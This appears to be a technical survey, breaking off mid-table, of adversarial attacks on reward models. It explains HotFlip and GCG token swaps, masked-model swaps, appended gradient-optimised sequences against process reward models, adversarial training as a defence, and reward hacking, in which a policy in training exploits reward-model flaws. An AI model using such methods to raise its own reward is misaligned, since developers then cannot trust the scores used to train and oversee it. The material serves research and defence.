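# Adversarial inputs against scalar reward models, and how generative judges compare

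## How a scalar reward model scores text and what an attacker can see

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models use reward models because a chatbot produces too many responses during training for people to rate them all. The developers collect a limited set of judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to rate the rest. The common kind, called a scalar reward model, returns a single number, the score.

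An adversarial input is a text that makes a model err because a person or search procedure designed it to. The relevant error in a reward model is a high score for a bad response. The damage can spread beyond that response, because developers use the scores to train other models, which learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

### From text to a number

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these embeddings through many layers. The last layer produces another vector at each position, called the hidden state. In a chatbot, an output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

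To build a scalar reward model, a developer removes that output layer and attaches a far smaller one, the reward head. In the standard design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out with code, the head takes the hidden state at the last real token. By that point the model has processed the whole prompt and the whole response. The head computes

r = w·h + b

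where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. If the language model underneath (the backbone) is Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 entries, so the head adds 4,097 numbers to a model of eight billion. All the head does is measure how far h extends along one direction. Backbones vary a great deal in size: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range from 350 million parameters to 70 billion.

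A related model, the process reward model, scores each step in a chain of reasoning, typically at the token that ends the step.

### Training on pairs

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to grade one response on a scale. The training data therefore consist of triples: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e^r and divide through, only the difference between the two scores survives:

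P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r)

Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the loss −log σ(r_c − r_r), averaged over the data. Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a chosen response scores 3.0 and a rejected one scores 1.0. The gap is 2, the predicted preference is σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Adding 100 to both scores changes them to 103 and 101, but the gap, the prediction and the loss stay the same. The constant b cancels in the same way, so this loss gives it no training signal. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the model could also add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. A response that scores 12 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores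 8 on another.

The loss also has little effect once the model scores a pair correctly by a wide margin. The strength of each correction is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and below 0.01 at a gap of 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this as an advantage, since training concentrates on the difficult pairs. It is more useful to an attacker that the loss compares only responses in the data set, which are mostly ordinary prose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that "only differences of rewards are supervised". A string of a kind that never occurs in the data appears in no term of the loss, so its score is whatever w·h happens to give.

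Strange text does not score high by default. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of 2,048 random tokens to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. The sequences averaged −3.42, against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. So the model generalises sensibly to random noise, at least on average. But training does not guarantee this for every odd string, and r has no upper limit, so an attacker only needs to find the exceptions.

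Even for ordinary responses, a preference label gives the model little to learn from, because it records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that scalar models therefore pick up surface features, such as politeness and detail, and miss qualities that take reasoning to check. If the chosen responses in the data tend to be more detailed, a model can lower its loss a fair amount by giving detailed responses higher scores.

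### What the scores are for

The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (or from AI feedback, when another model supplies the preferences). The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the usual objective as the average over prompts and responses of

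r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt and y the response. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price. Suppose the starting model gave some string of gibberish a log-probability of −500 and the policy now produces that string almost every time. The penalty is then about 500β, or 25 points of reward at an illustrative β of 0.05. That is a strong deterrent against gibberish, though only for as long as the gibberish earns less than 25 points extra.

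Reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in real quality, doesn't require a malicious person. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy itself as an adversary, because training rewards it for every weakness it happens to find in the reward model.

A second use is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N responses, scoring them all and keeping the top one. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows both uses, with reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour in social situations. The project used a language model to grade candidate answers, turned the grades into chosen and rejected pairs, and trained scalar reward models on two small Qwen3 backbones with the Bradley-Terry loss. Picking the best of 16 answers with the larger model raised the average grade on the project's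 own test from 3.60 to 3.92 on a five-point scale.

Their comparison with a general-purpose scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, is more informative. On CultureForest, a separate benchmark, the response that model scored highest out of 16 averaged 55.4, slightly below the 56.9 for a random pick. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy against the same reward model, the policy's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0, even as its score on their own test rose. We would expect this pattern from reward hacking, with a small loss under selection and a large one under training. The results don't prove it, though, because nobody had fitted the Skywork model to CultureForest's criteria for a good answer, and that mismatch could also have lowered the policy's score.

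In their own training runs, they capped the reward at 1 by subtracting the median score, dividing by a measure of spread and passing the result through σ. This limits the reward for an extreme raw score, which otherwise has no upper limit. It doesn't change the order of the responses, so a bad response with the highest raw score still ranks first.

The third use is data filtering. Developers score a large pool of candidate training examples with a reward model and keep those that score well. Bukharin and colleagues list this data selection among the uses of reward models.

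### Generative judges, and who still uses scalar models

A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as text. The developer supplies instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and a program extracts the grade or the preferred response from the judge's output. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes "answer-only" judges from "thinking" judges, which reason before giving a verdict. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, is a thinking judge. It works through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. Generative judges and scalar reward models are more similar than they look, because a judge computes the score of a verdict token from a hidden state much as a reward head computes r.

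*Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a different kind of judge but still calls scalar reward models the standard reward interface in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers' published recipes are more mixed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers dropped scalar reward models and had the model in training judge responses against written rubrics. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a generative judge with 235 billion parameters, citing earlier work in which such judges generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mix of fixed rules, generative judges and "outcome reward models", a label that different papers use for different designs.

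One reason to expect scalar models to stay in use is that they need less compute. A scalar model scores each response in a single pass through the network, while a judge that reasons must write out paragraphs, for perhaps millions of responses in one training run. It is less clear which kind is more accurate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, generative judges tended to score below scalar models on reward-model benchmarks, which is hard to square with the reasons Nvidia's developers give for switching.

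### The gradient of the score, and why tokens get in the way

Every operation between the embeddings and the score is differentiable. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore work out how the score would respond to a small change in any embedding. The calculation runs backwards from the score. At the head, the derivative of r with respect to h is simply w. Below the head, let e_i be the embedding at position i and J_i the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to e_i. The chain rule then gives

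g_i = ∂r/∂e_i = J_iᵀ w

One backward pass through the network computes g_i for every position. Adding a small vector δ to e_i changes the score by approximately g_i·δ, and the score rises fastest in the direction of g_i.

If reward models accepted vectors as input, an attacker could repeatedly compute the gradient and step along it. Tamber and colleagues use a similar method, projected gradient descent, for adversarial training, which means retraining a model on attack examples so that it scores them correctly. They shift all the embeddings by a small random amount, take one gradient step in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and keep the result within a fixed distance of the original embeddings.

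An outside attacker has to submit text. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the embedding at each position can take only about 128,000 values in a 4,096-dimensional space, and e_i + δ will almost never be one of them. Rounding to the nearest token tends to return the original token, and any other token may be too far away for the linear estimate to hold. Exhaustive search is also impractical, because a 100-token response allows about 12.8 million single-token replacements and roughly 80 trillion two-token replacements. Practical attacks use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then score the candidates with the reward model. HotFlip, the best-known method of this type, ranks token swaps by the gain estimated from the gradient.

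### Three levels of access

White-box access means having the model's weights. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight reward model can have this access. Several of the strongest scalar baselines are open-weight, including Skywork-Reward-V2, ArmoRM and INF-ORM, all named in *Open Rubric System*. The developers of a private reward model also have white-box access to their own model.

With score-only access, an attacker can submit inputs and read the scores, and has no weights or gradients to work with. A policy in training is in this position, as its update rule shows. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the policy's parameters θ is proportional to

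r(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y. The gradient in this expression belongs to the policy. The reward appears only as a multiplier, and the rule never calls for its derivative. (The derivative would not get through in any case, because the policy samples discrete tokens on the way.) An attacker can thus take standard training software, point it at a reward model and change the goal from good responses to bad ones with high scores. Both Bukharin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained attack models in this way. The first team also used the scores of a second reward model; the second needed nothing beyond the target's own scores.

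An outside user usually has no access to the reward model. For example, someone who posts text on the web that a developer later filters with a reward model sees neither its weights nor its scores. Such a user can still insert content that tends to work on models of this type without any tuning. Tamber and colleagues test this approach by putting random unrelated sentences into responses. The user can also build an attack on an open-weight model and hope that it works on the hidden one. Adversarial prompts against chatbots sometimes transfer between models, but that doesn't establish how often attacks transfer between reward models.

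### What counts as a successful attack

Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion for success. These criteria differ enough that rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

The loosest criterion for a successful attack is that the score rises at all. Tamber and colleagues use this criterion when they insert a stray sentence from an encyclopaedia into a chosen response. If the score rises, the model has moved it in the wrong direction, since the sentence cannot have improved the response. The rise may still be too small to change any decision.

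For token swaps, the same team uses a stricter criterion. They edit a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. Such a flip would change the outcome of best-of-N selection. Identifying one also requires no new quality judgment, because the original preference label already records which response is worse. That label predates the edits, however, so the criterion is valid only if the edits have not repaired the response.

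A third approach compares the score with a gold judgement, the assessment a study treats as correct. Bukharin and colleagues count a success when the target reward model scores one response above another and the gold judgement ranks them the other way round. Their gold judgement comes from a larger reward model in simulated experiments and from human raters or strong language models otherwise, and any of these can be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' variant, an attack succeeds if it outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The gold judgement there is implicit, since any reader can tell that gibberish is the worse answer.

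The choice of criterion can determine whether an attack appears to work. Bukharin and colleagues found that two similar responses can meet their basic criterion by chance, so they added a strict version for the simulated experiments. It requires the attack to score above the average for ordinary responses on the target model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary responses on the gold model. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, had a success rate on their test prompts of 18.8% by the basic criterion and zero by the strict one.

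## Token swaps that lift a rejected response above the chosen one

Tamber and colleagues used three methods to edit rejected responses until they outscored the chosen ones. HotFlip needs white-box access to the reward model, while the other two need only its scores. One of those two worked better than HotFlip.

### How HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap

At any position in the response, let e_old be the embedding of the current token, e_new the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the score. A swap moves the embedding by δ = e_new − e_old, so the linear approximation g·δ becomes the HotFlip estimate:

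change in score ≈ (e_new − e_old)·g

Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose g = (0.5, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0). Swapping in a token at (2, 0) moves the embedding by (1, 0), so the estimate is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = +0.5. Swapping in a token at (1, −1) moves it by (0, −1), so the estimate is 0 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = +1.0. HotFlip therefore ranks the token at (1, −1) first.

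The estimate takes very little compute. Once the attacker has the gradients, they can rank every single-token replacement in a response by multiplying known vectors, without running the model again.

It can also be badly wrong, because it assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate from the old embedding to the new one. Suppose the true change in the score for a movement (δ₁, δ₂) is 0.5δ₁ − δ₂ − 0.8δ₂². The gradient at the old token is still (0.5, −1), so the estimates don't change. But the true gain from the candidate at (1, −1) is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, while the true gain from the one at (2, 0) is 0.5, so the estimates ranked the two candidates in the wrong order. An attacker can discover this only by comparing the real scores of both edited texts, which is why the shortlist has to be rescored.

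Combining swaps adds a further error, because each estimate holds the rest of the text fixed, while the effect of one word usually depends on the words around it. Two swaps that are each estimated to add 1.0 to the score may together add much less than 2.0. A careful attacker recomputes the gradient after each swap before choosing the next.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this method to attack a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. The attack ranked character edits by the estimate, recomputed the derivatives after each edit and kept the ten most promising sequences of edits at each step. It succeeded on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only wrong answers that the classifier gave with at least 90% confidence.

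Ebrahimi and colleagues chose edits directly from the estimate. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) ran the model on each of the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position, because the estimate is imperfect. Zou, Wang and colleagues later used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to find strings that make a chatbot comply when a user adds them to a harmful request. At each step, GCG shortlists replacements at every position in the string, runs the model on a random sample of these edits, and keeps the best one.

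An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used the same kind of gradient estimate but chose a single position before considering replacements. GCG got the open chatbot Vicuna to produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt, so an attack's strength depends on how it searches as well as on the gradient. An attacker can also easily replace GCG's objective, the chatbot's probability of complying, with a reward model's score, and use the search either to edit a response or to optimise a sequence added to it.

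The method has changed little since. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how damage to the input spreads through a language model, uses gradients to shortlist 50 tokens, evaluates each directly, and keeps the original token if none of them does more harm. For every swap the attack accepts, the study also tests a random token in the same position as a control. Any change to a text may disturb a model, so the control shows whether the gradient attack does more damage than a random swap.

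### The attack on 300 rejected responses

Tamber and colleagues mainly attacked a reward model they had trained themselves. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and trained it on two public preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and the Skywork Reward Data Collection. This version had no adversarial training, so it serves as the undefended baseline.

The test prompts came from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and each had one chosen and three rejected responses. Tamber and colleagues discarded every prompt on which any of the reward models under evaluation already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, then sampled 100 of the rest. This gave 300 attacks of each type, one for each rejected response. Every successful attack therefore overturned a correct ranking. The filter also removed the prompts on which the models were least reliable, so the remaining cases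 were harder to attack.

All three editing methods used the same beam search. At each step, the search makes 16 edited candidates from each of 16 versions of the response, scores them with the reward model and keeps the best 16. With a limit of 512 steps, one attack can score up to 16 × 16 × 512 = 131,072 candidates. The full set of HotFlip attacks on one 3B reward model took about 24 hours on a single H100 data-centre GPU, or about five minutes per response.

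The crude method makes small edits to characters and words without regard to meaning or the gradient, so the result looks full of typos. The third method hides a word or token, has a masked language model (a model trained to fill in blanks) suggest plausible replacements, and tries them on the reward model.

As a separate test, Tamber and colleagues had a language model work a random, unrelated sentence into the chosen response, with no search and no feedback from the reward model. The undefended model gave these results:

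| Attack | Access | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token swaps guided by HotFlip | White-box | 95.3% | 93.8 |
| Crude character and word edits | Score-only | 93.3% | 97.9 |
| Swaps proposed by a masked language model | Score-only | 99.3% | 48.6 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | None | 2.33% | – |

In counts, HotFlip failed on 14 of the 300 responses, the crude edits on 20 and the masked-model swaps on 2.

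The last row isn't on the same scale as the others, because any rise in the score counts as a success there. The reward model still did well, since the insertions raised its score for the response only 2.33% of the time. The same kind of insertion raised the score in 31.2% of cases for a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a search query, and in 21.1% for a reranker, which sorts the passages a retriever has found.

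The large gap between the last row and the first three comes at least partly from feedback. A single blind change to a response usually lowers its score, but an attacker who can try thousands of changes and see the score of each will almost always lift the rejected response above the chosen one, even with edits as crude as typing errors.

### Why the gradient helped so little

On the reward model, masked-model swaps needed fewer steps than HotFlip, even though HotFlip has white-box access, and HotFlip was hardly faster than crude edits. HotFlip was the fastest method on the other models in the study. On the retriever, it needed an average of 16.2 steps, against 33.9 for masked-model swaps and 62.7 for crude edits. On the reranker, the averages were 61.8, 87.6 and 122.

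Model size alone can't explain why HotFlip's lead over crude edits shrinks from a factor of nearly four on the retriever (about 110 million parameters) to two on the reranker (600 million) and almost nothing on the reward model (3 billion). A straight-line estimate may work less well in a larger network, but Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, and there HotFlip did better against the 8B model than the 1B. It needed more steps than the crude edits on the 1B model (230 against 198) but fewer on the 8B (166 against 215).

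The task is a more likely reason. A retriever scores how well a passage matches a query, so a few words on the right topic can lift an irrelevant passage, and the gradient is a good way to find such words. A reward model scores the answer as a whole and is trained on fluent prose. Tamber and colleagues note that HotFlip's swaps tend to produce nonsense, while the masked model's swaps leave the text much more readable. A HotFlip swap may therefore raise the score with the new token but lose some of that gain by breaking the sentence. Nobody has tested this directly, and the crude edits are some evidence against it, because they also wreck the text and still nearly match HotFlip.

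A related search problem gives the idea some support. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. This is close to attacking a reward head, which also measures how far a hidden state extends along one direction. Their method takes about half its swaps from a gradient shortlist and half from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability at that position. It consistently beat GCG, but it also starts from better initial texts, so the result doesn't show how much the likely tokens contributed.

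The step counts are also hard to compare across methods, because a step in the crude method may change a single character, while a step in the masked-model method can replace a whole word. HotFlip also needs a backward pass to compute its gradients, which the other two methods don't. The difference between 93.8 and 97.9 steps is too small to interpret.

The comparison can still inform a decision about whether to publish a reward model's weights. Keeping this model's weights secret would have prevented the HotFlip attack but had no effect on the most successful one.

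### How the search budget changes the result

Success rates above 90% partly reflect how long the search may run, so they don't necessarily mean that the reward model has no resistance. In an appendix, Tamber and colleagues show how much search length matters, using crude edits against two versions of their retriever, one with no adversarial training and one with strong training against such edits.

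Testing with only a small search would have greatly overstated how much the training protected the retriever. With 8 beams, 8 candidates per beam and at most 128 steps, the attack succeeded on 72.16% of passages against the undefended retriever and 9.28% against the trained one. The full search used 16 beams, 16 candidates per beam and 512 steps, so it could score 131,072 candidates instead of 8,192. Its success rates were 99.66% against the undefended retriever and 78.01% against the trained one.

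The attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the budget. Tamber and colleagues chose the large budget so that they could measure how many edits a successful attack takes, and they warn readers not to take a high success rate as proof that adversarial training failed. The warning is fair, because a defence that doubles the number of edits also makes the attacker do more work, and an attacker with limited queries may give up. But a developer who reports a low success rate without the budget tells readers very little about how robust the model is.

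The appendix experiment covers only the retriever, so its exact figures don't apply to reward models. The mechanism should still apply, because the search against the reward model works the same way.

### Did the edited responses stay worse?

The original labels don't show whether the rejected responses were still worse after dozens of edits. Tamber and colleagues count successes from the scores alone and describe their approach as "content-agnostic". In their evaluation, no person or stronger model compares the edited response with the chosen one.

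Scrambling the letters of a bad answer will rarely turn it into a good one, and HotFlip's swaps mostly produce nonsense. Masked-model swaps are more likely to improve a response, because they produce readable text and can change what it says. If a rejected answer to a maths problem has one wrong number, a swap could correct it, and the reward model would then be right to raise the score.

One of the published examples comes close to this. The prompt asks for a guide to building a tool that generates racial slurs. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one complies in eight steps. The attack left the first five steps alone and edited the rest, and after 195 masked-model swaps the response outscored the refusal. The edited part was in broken English, and some of it warned that such content is dangerous to share or illegal to generate. Most readers would probably still prefer the refusal,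 because the first five steps still help with the harmful request. But the swaps moved the text towards a refusal, which is an improvement on this prompt, so the edited response deserved at least part of its higher score.

On such prompts, garbling a response can improve it, because harmful instructions are less harmful when nobody can read them. In the same example, the crude method needed 4,295 edits, far more than the main test's 512-step limit, and left the last steps of the response almost illegible. The chosen response was still clearly better, but the original label no longer accurately reflected the gap between the two.

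Researchers who study attacks on text classifiers have long counted an attack as valid only if a human reader would still give the edited text its original label. For *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort news stories by topic. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the attacked ones, so changing a few characters had barely affected the meaning. Word swaps were much more likely to change it, since replacing "good" with "bad", for example, reverses the sentiment of a film review. When swaps were limited to closely related words of the same part of speech, the attack could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly.

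Later studies found similar problems with word swaps. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults answered questions about texts from nine attacks. They gave the original label to 88.78% of the unedited texts and 71.86% of the attacked ones, and for two of the attacks they did little better than chance. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues tightened the rules of two synonym attacks until the edits preserved meaning and grammar by human standards, and the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

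*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) is the most relevant of these to the 99.3% figure, because some of the attacks it examined also got their words from a masked language model. It collected human ratings of individual swaps and concluded that taking the model's top 48 or 50 suggestions doesn't work without a further check on word similarity, because a word can fit its context and still change the meaning.

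These findings don't transfer directly to reward models, where an attack has an easier condition to meet. The edited response can lose its meaning entirely, as long as it remains worse than the chosen one. But the findings do show that a long series of plausible word swaps may change the correct label. When Bukharin and colleagues checked TextFooler's synonym swaps against a gold judgement, the swaps rarely succeeded. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues avoid this problem by testing reward models only with changes designed to preserve the meaning of a response or the correct ranking, so the original label should still hold.

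In a side experiment, Tamber and colleagues counted how often a single edit raises the score of a rejected response. They note that many of the masked-model swaps there may have been reasonable changes. The same doubt applies to the main result, so the 99.3% is best read as an upper limit on the share of real errors. The 93.3% rate for crude edits is firmer evidence that the reward model can be fooled. To check this, raters would have to compare only 300 pairs of responses for each attack.

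### Training the reward model on the attacks

Tamber and colleagues then retrained the reward model with extra loss terms for different kinds of attack: HotFlip swaps, crude edits, inserted sentences, paraphrases and projected gradient descent on the embeddings. A combined version used all of these except paraphrases, which had helped little. They did not train any version on masked-model swaps, so the results for those swaps show how well a defence carries over to an attack not used in training.

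| Reward model | HotFlip swaps | Crude edits | Masked-model swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.3% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| HotFlip training, medium strength | 68.3% | 73.7% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| HotFlip training, high strength | 42.0% | 30.3% | 89.7% | 1.04% |
| Sentence training, medium strength | 92.0% | 85.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined training, medium strength | 64.7% | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

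HotFlip training clearly works against HotFlip, and it helps about as much against crude edits. Sentence training almost eliminates the sentence attack but makes only a small difference elsewhere. Medium-strength training barely reduces the success of masked-model swaps. Combined training lowers their success rate from 99.3% to 97.0%, although it raises the average number of steps from 48.6 to 83.1. High-strength HotFlip training raises the average to 140 steps, but the attack still succeeds nine times out of ten.

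Tamber and colleagues describe these averages as steps per successful attack, but some look too high for that. On one defended reranker, the crude edits succeeded 30.2% of the time with an average of 450 steps out of a possible 512, which suggests that the averages may include failed attempts, counted as 512 steps each. If so, they overstate how many edits a successful attack needs, most of all for the best-defended models.

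The training barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Averaged over RewardBench 2 and a second benchmark of human preferences, the undefended model scored 63.3, the combined version 62.9, and the version trained with high-strength HotFlip 62.8. Accuracy therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer the medium setting, at least for this model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much smaller classifier. Training on HotFlip edits cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on noisy embeddings cut it only to 87.43%, just as projected gradient descent in the newer study left HotFlip's success rate at 92.7% at medium strength. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the remaining successes mainly to training against a weaker attack than the one used at test time. To limit computation during training, they had applied all the top-ranked edits at once after a single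 backward pass, while the attacker at test time could run a full beam search. Any defence that has to produce attack examples throughout training faces the same limit on computation.

More ordinary training data can also help, though unpredictably. The 3B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 uses the same Llama backbone and was trained on 26 million preference pairs, without adversarial training as far as Tamber and colleagues know. HotFlip succeeded against it 68.3% of the time, the same rate as against their own model after medium HotFlip training. The rate was 88.0% against the 8B version, which was trained on the same data, so a larger reward model isn't necessarily more robust.

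### The effect on a policy in training

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether the defence helps against a policy in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against 8B reward models that had been built with or without combined adversarial training, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting policies' answers to 1,774 prompts from two chat benchmarks. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

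With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the policy from the medium-strength reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%, with the rest tied. At a coefficient of 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The policy from the undefended reward model beat the original Llama by 55.5% to 39.2% at the lower coefficient, so most of the benefit of training did not depend on the defence.

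The policies trained against the defended reward models also tended to drift less from their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. We would expect this if they exploited fewer flaws in the reward models, but it isn't direct evidence of less reward hacking, because a weaker reward signal can also reduce drift.

Better accuracy could also explain part of the gain. At 8B, medium-strength training raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 66.9 to 67.8, and a more accurate reward model should train a better policy whether or not it is harder to attack. The high-strength version makes this explanation less convincing. Its benchmark score was 67.1, only slightly above the undefended model's, and its loss on held-out preference data was slightly worse. Yet its policy won by 46.5% to 42.5% at the lower coefficient, about the same margin. Robustness therefore probably contributed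 to the gain, although the significance tests cover variation between prompts, not between repeated training runs.

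## Optimised sequences added to wrong mathematical reasoning

Token swaps can accidentally improve a bad response, so their highest success rates are hard to interpret. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Reward Under Attack* by adding a sequence of tokens to the response and leaving its original text unchanged. They searched for one sequence that would raise the scores of eight wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems. One sequence can't correct eight different mistakes, so a large rise across the set is almost certainly the reward model's error.

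The attacks targeted three process reward models, which score each step of a solution: the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. These Skywork models are a different family from Skywork-Reward-V2. All three models are open-weight, and the search requires white-box access because it follows the gradient of the score.

### From step scores to one score

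Ranking solutions or training a policy usually requires one score per solution, so researchers need a rule for combining the step scores. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. They used the lowest step score for the Qwen model, which was trained to find errors.

An example on Qwen's model card shows how much the rule matters. The problem concerns pink and white plastic flamingos. The solution miscounts them in its second step and ends with 30, when the right answer is 24. The model gives the four steps 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00, which combine as follows:

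| Rule | Score for the whole solution |
|---|---|
| Last step | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.79 |
| Lowest step | 0.19 |
| Product | 0.19 |

The model caught the error, but the last-step rule throws that information away.

When ranking solutions, the developers of both families combined the scores of all the steps rather than using only the last. Skywork's model card describes averaging the scores, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) multiplied them in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the paper behind the Qwen model. The last-step rule helps an attacker who adds text at the end. If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.2, and the added text raises the last score to 0.95, the solution scores 0.95 under the last-step rule and 0.275 under the average.

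The output heads also differ from the single linear layer of an ordinary scalar reward model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describe a head with two linear layers. The code in vLLM, a program for running language models, puts a ReLU between them, an operation that sets negative values to zero. The second layer has two outputs, z₀ for a wrong step and z₁ for a right one, and the score is the probability

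p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)) = σ(z₁ − z₀)

Skywork's model card doesn't describe the layers of the model's head, but its example code also sets the model to return probabilities. Scores from all three models therefore stay between 0 and 1, unlike ordinary scalar scores.

The slope of σ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. A solution that the model confidently rejects therefore gives the attack's search very little gradient, even though its score has the most room to rise.

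### From free vectors to real tokens

Tiwari and colleagues started with the easiest version of the attack. They appended a single embedding to each wrong solution and used gradient ascent to move it anywhere in the embedding space. On Skywork-1.5B, this raised the average score substantially, but the resulting embedding matches no real token.

To get real tokens, they gave each added position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which has about 150,000 tokens in these models. The reward model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if a position puts 0.6 on token A and 0.4 on token B, the input there is 0.6e_A + 0.4e_B. This input changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient ascent still works.

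The blend must eventually become a single token, and an entropy penalty pushes it that way. The search maximises

average score − λ·Ω, with Ω = −Σ_i Σ_v p_(i,v) log p_(i,v)

where p_(i,v) is the probability of token v at position i. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. With one position and a vocabulary of three tokens, the penalty works out like this:

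| Probabilities | Entropy | Penalty at λ = 0.0001 | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.0001 | 0.103 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.00004 | 0.039 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first blend scores 0.95 and the pure token scores 0.90. At λ = 0.0001 the blend still scores higher, because the penalty hardly changes its score. At λ = 0.1 the blend's score falls to 0.847, below the pure token's score.

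Tiwari and colleagues raised λ between these two values over 1,000 iterations, so the search could explore blends early but had to settle on single tokens later. They also used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the probabilities at each iteration, to make the search more like sampling tokens.

The penalty grows with the length of the sequence because Ω adds up the entropy of every position. With 100 positions and λ at 0.1, an average entropy of only 0.1 per position gives a penalty of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 point, which is the entire range of the score. Towards the end, the search may therefore settle on the tokens that already have the highest probability, whether or not they score well. Gradient-guided swaps such as HotFlip don't have this problem because they score real tokens throughout.

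### Results on eight wrong solutions

The search used eight wrong solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Tiwari and colleagues then added the finished sequence to eight wrong solutions from AIME 2025 that the search had not used. For the Skywork models, they put the sequence after the solution. For the Qwen model, they put it between the question and the solution, because the model processes text from left to right and text after a wrong step can't change that step's score.

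| Reward model | Tokens added | Score on the 2024 solutions | Score on the 2025 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
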